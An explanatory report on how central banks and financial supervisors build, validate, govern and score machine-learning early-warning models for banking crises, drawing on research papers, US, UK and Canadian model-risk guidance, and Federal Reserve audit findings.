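# Model risk management for machine-learning early-warning systems at central banks and financial supervisors

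## What is an early-warning system, and what is model risk?

An early-warning system is a model that uses current data to estimate the chance of a future banking crisis, bank failure or spell of market stress, and signals when the estimate is high. Central banks and financial supervisors use such models because their remedies are slow. Banks need time to raise capital, which is far easier before losses arrive than after. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018), a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, notes that late action can burden taxpayers and the whole economy, while false alarms can lead to costly over-regulation.

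Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Model risk management is how an institution controls that risk. It lists and documents its models, has independent staff check them, monitors their performance and makes someone accountable for each one.

### What the models predict, and for whom

*A Systematic Review of Early Warning Systems in Finance* (Namaki, Eyvazloo and Ramtinnia, 2023) sorts 616 papers into work on bankruptcies, banking crises, currency crises and machine-learning forecasts. Grouping the systems by the event they predict is more useful to a public authority, because the event largely determines how much data is available and who can act on the result.

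Some models estimate the chance of a banking crisis in a whole country from quarterly national figures such as credit, property prices and the current account. Whether a crisis took place is partly a matter of judgement. *Identifying excessive credit growth and leverage*, by the European Central Bank economists Alessi and Detken (2014), uses a list of past crises. A banking system counts as in crisis if, for example, more than 20 percent of its loans have gone bad, banks holding at least 20 percent of its assets have closed, or the state has stepped in heavily to prevent losses. National experts then decided which episodes belonged on the list.

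Other models estimate the chance that a single bank will fail or fall into distress, mainly from the capital, bad loans, earnings and cash reported in its accounts. These accounts rarely go back as far as national statistics, but a country has many banks, so the modeller has more failures to learn from.

Models of market stress cover currencies, stocks and other markets where prices move daily, so researchers can identify stress events from the prices themselves. In *Are Crises Predictable?*, Wang and Zong (2020) describe a common method for stock markets: divide today's index by its highest value over a recent period, and call it a crisis when that ratio falls a set distance below its average, often 2.5 standard deviations. The method is quick and needs no panel of experts. Wang and Zong object that the cutoff is arbitrary, and a different cutoff gives the model a different list of crises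 to learn from.

Two groups of officials read the results. Microprudential supervisors oversee the soundness of individual banks, and if the estimate for one bank is high, they can send in inspectors or require the bank to hold more capital. Macroprudential officials are in charge of measures meant to protect the financial system as a whole, and they mainly use the country-level models.

One of their chief tools is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must build up when system-wide risk is rising, normally between zero and 2.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Authorities announce an increase up to 12 months ahead but can release the buffer at once when trouble comes, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The Basel Committee, the international body that sets capital standards for banks, distinguishes this aim in *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026)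 from keeping each bank solvent, which it assigns to other capital requirements.

### One warning, from data to decision

Analysts have to transform raw statistics before using them to produce a warning. Total credit in a country nearly always grows, so they can learn little from its level alone. They divide it by GDP and measure how far the ratio is above its long-run trend, a distance called the credit-to-GDP gap. In a fair test, they compute the trend using only data up to the quarter in question. Because statistics come out late, Alessi and Detken gave their model figures that were one quarter old.

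The reshaped indicators then go into a model. Four types recur in this field:

- A logit multiplies each indicator by one fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone can read off which indicators push the estimate up.
- A decision tree sorts each case through a chain of yes-or-no questions, each about one indicator and one cutoff, until the case lands in a group of similar past cases.
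- A random forest grows many such trees, each on a random draw of the data and with a random choice of indicators at each question, and averages their answers.
- A neural network passes the indicators through layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum and bends it. It can fit almost any pattern, including patterns that are there by accident.

Alessi and Detken published a decision tree that is simple enough to follow by hand. It covers the euro-area countries, Britain, Denmark and Sweden. It first checks whether the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, is above 18 percent. If it is, the tree checks whether bank credit exceeds 92 percent of GDP and, if so, whether credit to households exceeds 54.5 percent of GDP. When a country exceeds all three cutoffs, the model estimates a 90 percent probability that a crisis is near, because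 90 percent of past cases in that group came shortly before one.

A fair number of countries were in this group at the end of 2012. Italy had passed the first cutoff, and Greece the second, by only a couple of percentage points, so a modest revision of the statistics could have sent either country down another branch of the tree. Alessi and Detken advise caution with their 90 percent figure, because a tree that fits past data closely tends to produce frequencies near 0 or 1.

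Next, someone has to choose the threshold above which a probability becomes a signal. The choice depends on how the authority weighs missed crises, which no signal preceded, against false alarms, which are signals that no crisis followed. Alessi and Detken put the threshold at 50 percent for a policymaker who minds both errors equally, and lower for one who minds missed crises more.

Beutel and colleagues weigh the errors differently, comparing the share of pre-crisis quarters that the model misses with the share of calm quarters that it flags. Their logit with ten indicators, fitted to the whole sample, had a threshold of 10.9 percent. Pre-crisis quarters made up just under 10 percent of their data, so a signal from that model means roughly that risk is above its usual level, not that a crisis is more likely than not.

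Researchers also need to define a pre-crisis window, the period before a crisis in which a signal counts as correct. Beutel and colleagues use a window of 5 to 12 quarters, while Alessi and Detken accept signals up to four years ahead. Alessi and Detken would therefore count a signal 14 quarters before a crisis as correct, and Beutel and colleagues would count it as a false alarm.

At the near end of the window, the crisis is five quarters away. If the statistics take one quarter to appear and banks get four quarters' notice of a higher buffer, the committee has no time left to deliberate.

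In the last step, people consider the signal. According to its *Finanzstabilitätsbericht 2025* (financial stability report), the Bundesbank looks for systemic risks and can propose warnings and recommendations to Germany's Financial Stability Committee. In France, the High Council for Financial Stability makes the decision under a principle the French Treasury describes as "guided discretion". Members look at a set of indicators together with qualitative information, and no automatic rule determines their decision.

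Similarly, under the Basel Committee's guidance, authorities must calculate and publish the credit-to-GDP gap, but they need not give it a dominant role, and they should explain how they used it.

A tree can also help such a committee choose its tool. For the countries in the 90 percent group, Alessi and Detken suggest a buffer against lasting structural risk, because the cause is the amount of debt itself. The countercyclical buffer suits a neighbouring group, where bank credit is below 92 percent of GDP but well above its trend.

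### How the methods changed

The main approaches of the 1990s appeared in a single 1998 issue of the International Monetary Fund's journal. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, tracked indicators such as exports and share prices one at a time and treated any that crossed its threshold as a warning of a crisis within 24 months. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1998), in *The Determinants of Banking Crises in Developing and Developed Countries*, combined several causes in one logit and found that crises tended to break out when growth was low and inflation high. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, tested the threshold method at the Federal Reserve and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses. Interest surged after the 2008 crisis, and more than 90 percent of the papers that Namaki and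 colleagues reviewed date from after 2006. Alessi and Detken applied machine learning by growing a forest of 100,000 trees, but they called it a "black-box model" whose predictions would be hard to defend and used it only to choose the indicators for a single readable tree. Central banks also continued to use logits. Coudert and Idier (2016), in *An Early Warning System for Macro-prudential Policy in France*, built a system for the Banque de France from a large set of logits with four indicators each. Studies still disagree on whether the newer methods predict better. Beutel and colleagues found that the logit did better on data the models had not seen, while Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, found that most machine-learning models did better than the logit, using data from 17 countries going back to 1870.

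### Two ways to go wrong, and three kinds of check

The usual account of model risk comes from rules for commercial banks. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), since replaced by its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), traced the risk to two sources. A model may contain basic errors that make its output inaccurate for its intended purpose, or people may apply a sound model to the wrong question or misunderstand its limits.

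One example of model error is an early-warning system that treats every wide credit-to-GDP gap as a sign of excessive lending. The gap can also widen because GDP has fallen, without any lending boom, and the system will then raise its estimate of crisis risk for the wrong reason.

A model that works as intended can still be misused. Beutel and colleagues excluded crises that came entirely from abroad, because their models relate each country's risk to its own indicators and cannot capture contagion. If banks in a neighbouring country were failing, a committee would be misusing such a model if it took a low estimate to mean that its own country was safe.

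Validation is an independent check that a model is soundly designed, performs as its developers claim and suits its intended use. Independent means that the checkers did not build the model and have no stake in the result. The Federal Reserve divided validation into three parts.

One part of validation is assessing whether the model's design is sound. The validator examines the theory, the data and the choice of indicators, along with the evidence for each. For an early-warning model, the validator typically checks whether the trend used to calculate the credit gap includes data from later years.

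Validators also compare forecasts with outcomes, usually through a backtest, in which they run the model on a past period that its builders did not use and count how often it was right.

The last is ongoing monitoring, since a model can become less reliable even if its code doesn't change. Bank credit was the most important indicator in Alessi and Detken's random forest, but they expected tighter rules on banks to shift lending to non-banks, which would make bank credit a shrinking share of total credit.

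### Why these models are hard to validate

A commercial bank can check a credit-card model against new defaults every month, but a central bank may wait decades for a new crisis to check its model against. The dataset that Beutel and colleagues assembled covers 15 advanced economies over more than 45 years and contains 22 crises. It has 171 pre-crisis quarters and 1,608 calm ones, but the pre-crisis count overstates the evidence because each crisis supplies up to eight neighbouring quarters that look much alike.

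The crises are also not independent of one another. By Beutel and colleagues' dates, five of the 22 began in 1991 and eight between mid-2007 and early 2009. A model that does well on this record may have learned little beyond the features of two international episodes.

The scarcity of crises can also force a trade-off between two parts of validation, justifying a model's design on economic grounds and testing it against outcomes. There are good economic reasons to include the debt service ratio, the indicator at the top of Alessi and Detken's tree. Beutel and colleagues left it out because the longest series they could get began in 1980, and using it would have removed five of the 13 crises before 2007 from their sample.

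A quarter can be labelled calm only after 12 further quarters have passed without a crisis. A modeller forecasting in early 2006 could therefore train the model only on data up to early 2003, unless a crisis since then had already determined how to label later quarters. The risks behind the 2008 crisis were building up during the three missing years. The same delay affects monitoring, so a model that stopped working today could go on issuing estimates for years before the data showed that it had failed.

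Finally, a warning can change the outcome. If an authority raises the buffer after a signal and no crisis follows, a simple count treats the signal as a false alarm, even if it was right and the policy worked. The list that Alessi and Detken used partly corrects for this by adding four episodes, including the Netherlands in 2002 and 2003, in which a crisis seemed likely if policy or an outside event had not intervened. This correction depends on expert opinion about what would have happened otherwise.

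In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve asked banks that have too little data for the usual tests to pay more attention to a model's limits, and to tell senior managers about those limits before they make decisions. The managers can then adjust the output, restrict what the model is used for, or rely more on other methods. At a central bank, the members of the committee that sets the capital buffer would need this information.

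## What rules apply to a supervisor's own models, and are they followed?

Supervisors wrote the detailed rules on model risk for the commercial banks they oversee, and those rules do not require a central bank to check its own early-warning system. Some authorities have promised to apply the same principles to themselves. The fullest evidence on how well such promises are kept comes from the Federal Reserve, because government auditors have published three reports on its models since 2015. The auditors found that Federal Reserve officials accepted the principles but were often slow to apply them.

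### What the principles ask for

Under the usual principles, a central bank that has built a logit model to estimate the risk of a banking crisis would first enter it in its inventory, a register of the models that it uses, is developing or has recently retired. *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022), a report by the Federal Reserve's independent Office of Inspector General, summarises what the 2011 guidance expected of such a register. Each entry should describe the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions on it. The entry can also helpfully list the sources of the inputs, the date of the last update, how long the model should remain valid, and who is responsible for developing and validating it.

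One named party should keep the register for the whole institution, because some risks show up only when someone looks at the models together. If the crisis logit and a model of mortgage losses use the same property-price index, an error in the index will distort both results. A committee might then take the agreement between them as confirmation.

No institution can check every model with equal care, so it has to rank them. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance ranks models by materiality, which depends on how much a model's output affects decisions and on what the model is for. A commercial bank can often measure the effect on decisions by the size of the loan portfolio concerned. A central bank's crisis logit has no such portfolio, so the bank would have to rank it by the policy decision it informs. The logit would rank high if officials used it to propose a countercyclical capital buffer.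 The same equations in a research paper would rank low until someone began citing the results to the policy committee. For models of low materiality, an institution may do little more than list them and watch for a change in use.

Validation should normally come before first use. The Federal Reserve expects the people who challenge a model to have the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Standing is easy to overlook, but without it a junior economist who notices that the credit trend includes data from later years may be unable to stop the model from going to the committee. Independence is harder for a small central bank, where the few people who understand crisis models have often built them. It could ask another central bank to review the model. The Federal Reserve accepts outside help as long as the institution oversees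 the work.

If an institution needs to use a model before validation is finished, the Federal Reserve expects much the same precautions as for a model with too little data to test it, and perhaps closer monitoring.

Validators usually find faults, and someone has to make sure the developers correct them. Because the 2011 guidance gave no specific method for this, the OIG turned to a 2013 bulletin from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the large US mortgage-finance companies. It recommended recording every finding with its date, status, deadline and the person responsible for fixing it. Senior managers should get regular reports from this record, so that a serious fault cannot go uncorrected for years without their knowledge.

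### How the American standard changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

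The agencies describe the new guidance as principles without enforceable standards, and say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The 2011 text was not law either, and in 2021 the agencies adopted rules that limit the force of all their guidance. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely, but an examiner would need to show an unsafe practice, not just a gap in the paperwork.

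The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank can generally rely on its own internal practices, unless it uses many complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking. The agencies also don't specify how often banks should repeat a validation. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

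The definition of a model is also narrower, now covering only a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" and excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that flags any bank with bad loans above 5 percent would fall outside it. The decision tree that Alessi and Detken built for European countries looks like a short list of rules, but it would probably still count as a model because they derived its cutoffs statistically.

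The guidance covers machine learning but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps on its own, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. A random forest that estimates crisis risk is therefore the kind of model the principles cover, but a system in which a language model reads bank reports is not.

In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including the types of AI they had left out. They did not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The OCC has, however, given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its term for AI. The framework lists extensions to model risk management alongside testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge (OCC, 2026).

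The 2026 guidance is a weaker standard for a public authority than the 2011 guidance it replaced. The Federal Reserve now defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, while the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences of any kind. The older definition fits a central bank better because little of the harm from a missed crisis or a false alarm appears in the bank's own accounts. The 2011 guidance also listed what a model inventory could usefully contain, which gave auditors specific items to check. The new guidance calls only for enough information to understand the risks.

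Britain and Canada have chosen wider coverage. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It applies from a model's design through review, deployment and monitoring to retirement, and the amount of checking at each stage depends on the model's risk rating.

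| | United States, 2026 guidance | United Kingdom, SS1/23 | Canada, E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Main audience | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Banks, building societies and large investment firms that may use their own models to set capital | Federally regulated banks and insurers of any size |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded; the definition of a model names AI and machine learning |

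The British regulator also asks firms to consider applying the principles to complex fixed rules that have a material effect on business decisions, even when those rules do not count as models. The same approach would suit central banks, because a threshold on a single indicator, such as the credit-to-GDP gap, can influence a buffer decision as much as a statistical model can.

### What binds the authorities themselves

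All three texts are about firms, so an authority chooses whether to apply them to its own work. In practice, the pressure to do so comes from auditors who compare its conduct with what it has told banks to do.

The Federal Reserve expects its managers and staff to comply with its 2011 model risk guidance for banks when they run its stress tests, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015). Under its charter, the committee that oversees the Federal Reserve's other important supervisory models was to follow the guidance only "to the extent possible and appropriate". That qualification may be reasonable, since a public authority lacks some of the things the guidance assumes, such as a trading book, but it also lets the committee decide where the principles apply.

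The Federal Reserve governs its stress-test models more closely than any of its other models. They estimate how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical deep recession, not how likely that recession is. Like early-warning systems, they are hard to validate against outcomes. The hypothetical recession never happens, so validators can't compare projected losses with actual ones and have to rely heavily on the models' design and on evidence from earlier downturns.

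In its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* of 2019, the Federal Reserve published the principles that it applies in building these models. It aims for projections that are independent of the banks' own estimates, forward-looking, comparable from one bank to the next, robust and stable, conservative, and able to capture severe stress. It also prefers simple methods where they will do. On validation, it commits itself to keeping validators structurally separate from developers, to employing technically competent ones, and to giving them enough stature to be heard. (Publishing the models in full raises another problem, that banks may arrange their business to suit them.)

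The validators belong to the System Model Validation group, which the Federal Reserve set up in 2016 and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis leads. Its staff have backgrounds in economics, statistics, finance, risk management and auditing, and they bring in experts from elsewhere in the Federal Reserve System when a model requires specialist knowledge. They examine each model's method, code and performance, but they do not decide whether supervisors may use it.

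### Two audits of the stress tests

The Federal Reserve OIG's 2015 audit covered the validation of the stress-test models and, where relevant, their wider governance. In 2014 the Federal Reserve's validators had already reviewed their own performance and that of the wider programme three times, and had concluded that their staffing was out of line with industry practice. The OIG credited them with this and made eight recommendations.

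Several of these concerned the reviewers. Some models depended on a small pool of specialists, so if one person left, there could be nobody able to check them. The planned remedy was a dedicated staff, but reviewers who examine the same model year after year may stop questioning its assumptions, so the OIG asked for a process to ensure fresh scrutiny.

Another weakness was that developers sometimes changed a model late in the annual cycle, and reviewers could not validate those changes under the staffing arrangements of the time. The version that produced the results could therefore differ from the validated version. The OIG recommended that the Federal Reserve define which late changes were material and have independent reviewers validate every material one.

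The inventory also lacked several fields that the Federal Reserve's own guidance required or considered useful. The validation reports did not make it easy for managers to see what had limited the reviewers' work, so a manager could have mistaken an incomplete check for a full one that found no problems.

The Federal Reserve generally agreed with the recommendations and said it had already completed or begun some of the work. The creation of the validation group in 2016 fits the staffing change the Federal Reserve had planned.

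A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the same stress tests more broadly. Its staff read internal documents and validation reports and interviewed Federal Reserve staff and officials from 19 banking institutions. *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016) makes 15 recommendations. Many concern how the Federal Reserve explained its decisions to banks and chose its scenarios, and one addresses a gap that no review of individual models would reveal.

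The Federal Reserve's stress test combines the results of several models, including models of losses and income, with assumptions about dividends and other capital payments to calculate each bank's final capital ratio. The GAO found that the Federal Reserve had concentrated on managing the risk of the individual models and had not examined how its modelling choices affected the overall results. It had not carried out the sensitivity and uncertainty analyses that its own guidance for banks described as important.

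Suppose, for example, that ten component models feed the final ratio, each with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical error of the total is 0.2 × √10, or about 0.6 points. If all ten models rely on the same mistaken assumption about house prices, their errors can add up to 2 points. A bank that finishes the test 1 point above the minimum therefore looks fairly safe if the errors are unrelated, but its pass means very little if they move together. Validators who examine the models one at a time would find the same typical error of 0.2 points in both cases.

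The Federal Reserve also generally agreed with the GAO. At the time, an objection to a bank's capital plan could restrict its dividends and share buybacks, so uncertainty about the total mattered directly to the banks.

The same lesson applies to early-warning systems, which also work in steps, from trend to model to threshold. A central bank that validates only the logit does not check the trend, and an error in the trend carries through to the signal.

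### The bank-surveillance models

The models in the 2022 audit come closest to early warning. The Federal Reserve uses these two families of models to decide which banks need more attention from supervisors, and its OIG examined how it governed and validated them in 2020 and 2021.

SABR (Statistical Assessment of Bank Risk) has one version for banks that the Federal Reserve supervises directly and another for holding companies, the firms that own banks. Each institution gets its latest composite rating, which is the overall score from examiners, followed by a letter from A to F that compares it with others that have the same composite rating. An institution rated 2F, on a scale where 1 is best, looked sound to its last examiners but has much weaker figures than its peers. Staff use the ratings to help decide which institutions to put on a Watch List, and may respond to serious deterioration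 with an early examination.

BETR (Bank Exams Tailored to Risk) assesses risks within a single bank. It has separate models for risks such as credit, liquidity, interest rates, earnings and money laundering, and combines their output with examiners' judgement to classify each activity as low, moderate or high risk. The models estimate the potential for bad outcomes, such as severe losses or a supervisory downgrade, over the next 12 to 24 months under unfavourable market conditions. Examiners use the results as a starting point for deciding how much time to spend on each area of the bank.

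When the Federal Reserve introduced SABR in 2006, the system used conventional regression models to estimate the chance of a worse supervisory rating and the chance that a bank would fail or become critically short of capital within two years. The OIG's audit did not cover model development, so it does not establish whether later versions of SABR, or any of the BETR models, use machine learning. Its findings concern the management of models that supervisors rely on, not machine learning in particular, but the same management would have to handle a random forest, whose workings are harder to check.

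Two bodies were responsible for checking these models. The Committee on Supervisory Model Oversight, formed in December 2019, reviewed a model's general approach and then its design, calibration and performance. It could find the model fit for use, fit for use with extra controls, or unfit for use. The committee helped guide the models' development, so it was not independent. When it judged a model ready, it passed the model to the System Model Validation group for an independent check.

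By July 2022, only two of the 11 SABR and BETR models in use had been through both stages:

| Progress by July 2022 | Models in use |
|---|---|
| Committee review and independent validation | 2 |
| Committee review only | 2 |
| Neither | 7 |

The validators had last checked one of the two fully reviewed models in December 2020. The seven models that had been through neither stage predated the committee. A Federal Reserve official told the auditors that the committee was waiting for developers to update those models before reviewing them. Waiting saves effort if the update comes soon, but supervisors kept using the old versions in the meantime.

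The Federal Reserve's surveillance staff did check the models each quarter, comparing their output with what then happened to the banks and running backtests. This monitoring is valuable and can reveal poor performance far sooner than any test of a country-level crisis model. But the surveillance unit also develops algorithms, so its monitoring cannot replace a check by people with no stake in the result. Backtests also cannot show whether the code does what its developers intended or whether users understand the output.

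The committee's members were volunteers with other main jobs. They had a backlog of older models, and in 2020 they spent much of their time working out how the pandemic might affect the models. Committee members told the auditors that the validation group gave priority to the stress tests and did not always have time for SABR and BETR. The group's leaders agreed about the priority but said they had staff available. Spare validation staff would not have shortened the queue, because a model could not reach them until the committee had finished with it.

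Users of the seven models needed at least to know that nobody had validated them. The 2011 guidance allowed a bank to use a model before validation if it documented this and told users and senior managers. The OIG could not always tell from the documents whether the Federal Reserve had done so, and staff acknowledged that the committee had no formal process for it. An examiner planning a visit could have relied on a BETR classification without knowing that its model was still waiting for review.

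The committee kept two inventories, one of which covered only SABR and BETR. The other was meant to list all the important supervisory models outside the stress tests, but it contained no BETR models and nobody had updated it since October 2020. Neither recorded whether a model was working properly or when its next validation was due. The committee's minutes and an internal website listed the faults that reviewers had found, and the auditors had to search both to learn whether developers had fixed them.

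The Federal Reserve accepted all seven of the OIG's recommendations. It planned to merge the inventories, introduce formal tracking of findings, recommend extra controls for models still awaiting validation, and report on them to senior staff. All of these steps had deadlines in the first half of 2023. The audit records only these plans, so it cannot show how many of the seven models have since been validated.

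Together, the two OIG audits show that one part of the Federal Reserve did not learn from another. In 2015 the auditors asked the staff running the stress tests to specify who maintained the model inventory and how often they should update it. Seven years later they made almost the same request to the staff overseeing the surveillance models, in the same division. The stress tests are public and affect what the largest banks may pay their shareholders, whereas the surveillance models guide internal decisions about banks with less than $100 billion in assets, so fewer outsiders have reason to ask about them. Most central banks' early-warning models are more like the surveillance models, in that they guide internal decisions and fewer outsiders have reason to ask about them.

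### What other central banks disclose

Elsewhere, most of the evidence is self-reported by central banks. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that the Irving Fisher Committee, a network of central-bank statisticians, carried out in late 2024. Of the 60 jurisdictions that answered, 5 percent had published a policy on the use of AI, 30 percent had an internal one, 33 percent were writing one and 32 percent had none.

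The survey covered all kinds of AI, including chatbots, so having a policy does not show that a central bank has validated a particular crisis model. The central banks were mainly worried about data privacy and cyber security, and three quarters of them restricted the use of AI tools. These restrictions protect confidential data but do not help detect wrong estimates.

Individual departments had developed about two thirds of the AI projects, and a dedicated unit had developed only a fifth. When a central bank's departments build their own models, an inventory is more useful, because the people who built a crisis model may be the only ones who know it exists. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has advised central banks to manage AI through the "three lines of defence" that many of them already use: the staff who run a system, a separate risk function and internal audit.

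### What a good model document would contain

According to the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, documentation helps work continue when circumstances change and lets an institution track recommendations and exceptions. No regulator has written a documentation template for early-warning systems, but the principles and the audit findings suggest what one should include. Validators and future developers need the full documentation, while committee members need a first page with the model's purpose, its main limits and whether anyone independent has checked it.

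- The decision that the model informs, the people who use it, and the uses for which it is unsuitable.
- The list of past crises or failures, the pre-crisis window, and the names of those who settled disputed cases.
- The source and publication delay of every series, with a saved copy of the figures as they stood when the developers fitted the model.
- The reasons for each indicator, the alternatives that the developers rejected, and the code and settings that another person would need to reproduce the results.
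- The backtest results beside those of a simpler model, and how far they change with a different window or list of crises.
- The threshold, the weights on missed crises and false alarms behind it, and the person or committee that chose them.
- The date and author of each validation, and every open finding with its deadline and the person responsible.
- The monitoring schedule, the results that would trigger a review, and the person who can withdraw the model.
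- A log of each signal and of what officials did in response, including the occasions when they overruled the model.

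## How is a warning scored as right or wrong?

In a backtest, most researchers score each country one quarter at a time. The model either signalled or did not, and a crisis either followed or did not, so each scored quarter has one of four outcomes. The illustrative counts below assume 1,000 quarters, 100 of them in the pre-crisis window, and a model that flagged 80 of those 100 as well as 162 calm quarters.

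| | A crisis followed within the window | No crisis followed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Correct warning: 80 | False alarm: 162 |
| No signal | Missed crisis: 20 | Correct silence: 738 |

The columns show that the model missed 20 of the 100 pre-crisis quarters, or 20 percent, and raised a false alarm in 162 of the 900 calm quarters, or 18 percent. A committee will also want to know how likely a warning is to be right. The top row shows that only 80 of the 242 signals were right, or 33 percent. Calm quarters outnumber pre-crisis quarters nine to one, so even an 18 percent false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct warnings. A committee member who hears only that rate could easily assume that about four warnings in five are right.

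The score also depends on whether researchers count quarters or whole crises. If a model signals in six of the eight quarters in a pre-crisis window, counting by quarter gives two misses, although the committee had ample warning. *Evaluating EWIs* (2018), a BIS note on early-warning indicators, counts whole crises instead. Its British data contain two crises, in 1991 and 2007, so the hit rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A threshold of 9 for the credit-to-GDP gap catches both crises, but a threshold above 11.5 misses the one in 2007, which halves the hit rate.

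Beutel and colleagues exclude from the table the four quarters just before a crisis, when a warning would come too late to be useful but would not be false. They also exclude the crisis itself.

### Weighing the two errors

A model that signals more often misses fewer crises and raises more false alarms, so nobody can rank models without deciding how bad each error is. The usual scoring formula follows the approach of Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, who ranked indicators by a policymaker's relative dislike of the two errors. The loss is

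L(μ) = μ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − μ) × (false-alarm rate)

The weight μ lies between 0 and 1 and represents how much the policymaker dislikes missed crises. At 0.5, the missed-crisis rate and the false-alarm rate count equally. At 0.8, a percentage point on the missed-crisis rate counts four times as much as a percentage point on the false-alarm rate.

A policymaker with no model could still follow a fixed rule. Never signalling misses every crisis, at a loss of μ, while always signalling raises a false alarm in every calm quarter, at a loss of 1 − μ. Relative usefulness compares the model with the better of these two rules:

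Ur = 1 − L(μ) / min(μ, 1 − μ)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that scores below 0 is worse than the fixed rule. For the model in the table, L(0.5) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.19, and Ur is 1 − 0.19/0.5 = 0.62.

The next table compares this model, A, with a weaker model, B, which catches the same 80 percent of pre-crisis quarters but has a 31 percent false-alarm rate. The last column shows the results if model A's users lower its threshold until it catches 95 percent of those quarters, which raises its false-alarm rate to 40 percent.

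| Illustration | Model A | Model B | Model A, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct signals / all signals | 80 / 242 (33%) | 80 / 359 (22%) | 95 / 455 (21%) |
| Usefulness at μ = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Usefulness at μ = 0.8 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.40 |

At μ = 0.8, with the thresholds unchanged, model A is barely better than a permanent alarm and model B is worse. Model A can still be useful to someone who fears crises, but its threshold was chosen for someone with different preferences. Lowering the threshold raises its usefulness at μ = 0.8 to 0.40, even though a smaller share of its warnings is then right. A validator who changes μ without choosing the threshold again is therefore testing the model with a threshold meant for a different μ.

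When pre-crisis quarters are rarer than calm ones, weighting the two error rates equally makes a single missed quarter count for more than a single false alarm. With 100 pre-crisis quarters and 900 calm ones, one missed quarter counts as much as nine false alarms at μ = 0.5 and as much as 36 at μ = 0.8. Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed a formula that accounts for the rarity of crises, so that μ applies to single errors. By that formula, model A scores −0.82 at μ = 0.5, because it makes 182 errors where never warning would make 100. It scores 0.62 again at μ = 0.9.

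Alessi and Detken replied that this version is too sensitive to small changes in μ and is hard to use for policy. In the illustration, the values of μ that matter are indeed clustered near 1. Either formula works if everyone knows which one is in use, but if a report gives only "μ = 0.5", the reader can't tell whether the result is 0.62 or −0.82.

### Setting the threshold on past data

Modellers usually try every possible threshold and keep the one with the highest usefulness. In a fair test they can use only data from before the forecast, because choosing the threshold after seeing the test results would bias the test in the model's favour. Lang, Peltonen and Sarlin set out the procedure in *A framework for early-warning modeling with an application to banks* (2018). They fit the model on everything known up to the previous period, pick the best threshold for those data, apply both to the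 current period, record the result, and then move forward one period and repeat.

Even a properly chosen threshold can perform poorly in a different period. When Beutel and colleagues fitted their ten-indicator logit to data up to mid-2005, the best threshold was 8.1 percent. When they fitted it only to the years from mid-2005 to 2016, in which pre-crisis quarters were far more common, the best threshold was 39.2 percent. Applied to the earlier decades, the second version missed 35 percent of pre-crisis quarters and gave false alarms in 38 percent of calm ones. Its usefulness was 0.27, against 0.69 for the first version applied to the later years.

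Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) argue in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* that modellers should stop searching for the best threshold, because the search picks up chance patterns in the data. When they simulated indicators unrelated to the events, the search still found a threshold with positive usefulness, though the gain shrank as they added observations. The threshold also changes each time new data arrive, so a country's signal can switch on even though its estimated risk has not changed.

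Their alternative is to derive the threshold from preferences before fitting the model. The policymaker should signal once the expected loss from staying silent exceeds the expected loss from a false alarm. If a missed quarter is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If it is as bad as 36, the threshold falls to about 2.7 percent. The 10 percent threshold is close to the 10.9 percent that Beutel and colleagues found by searching with equal weights.

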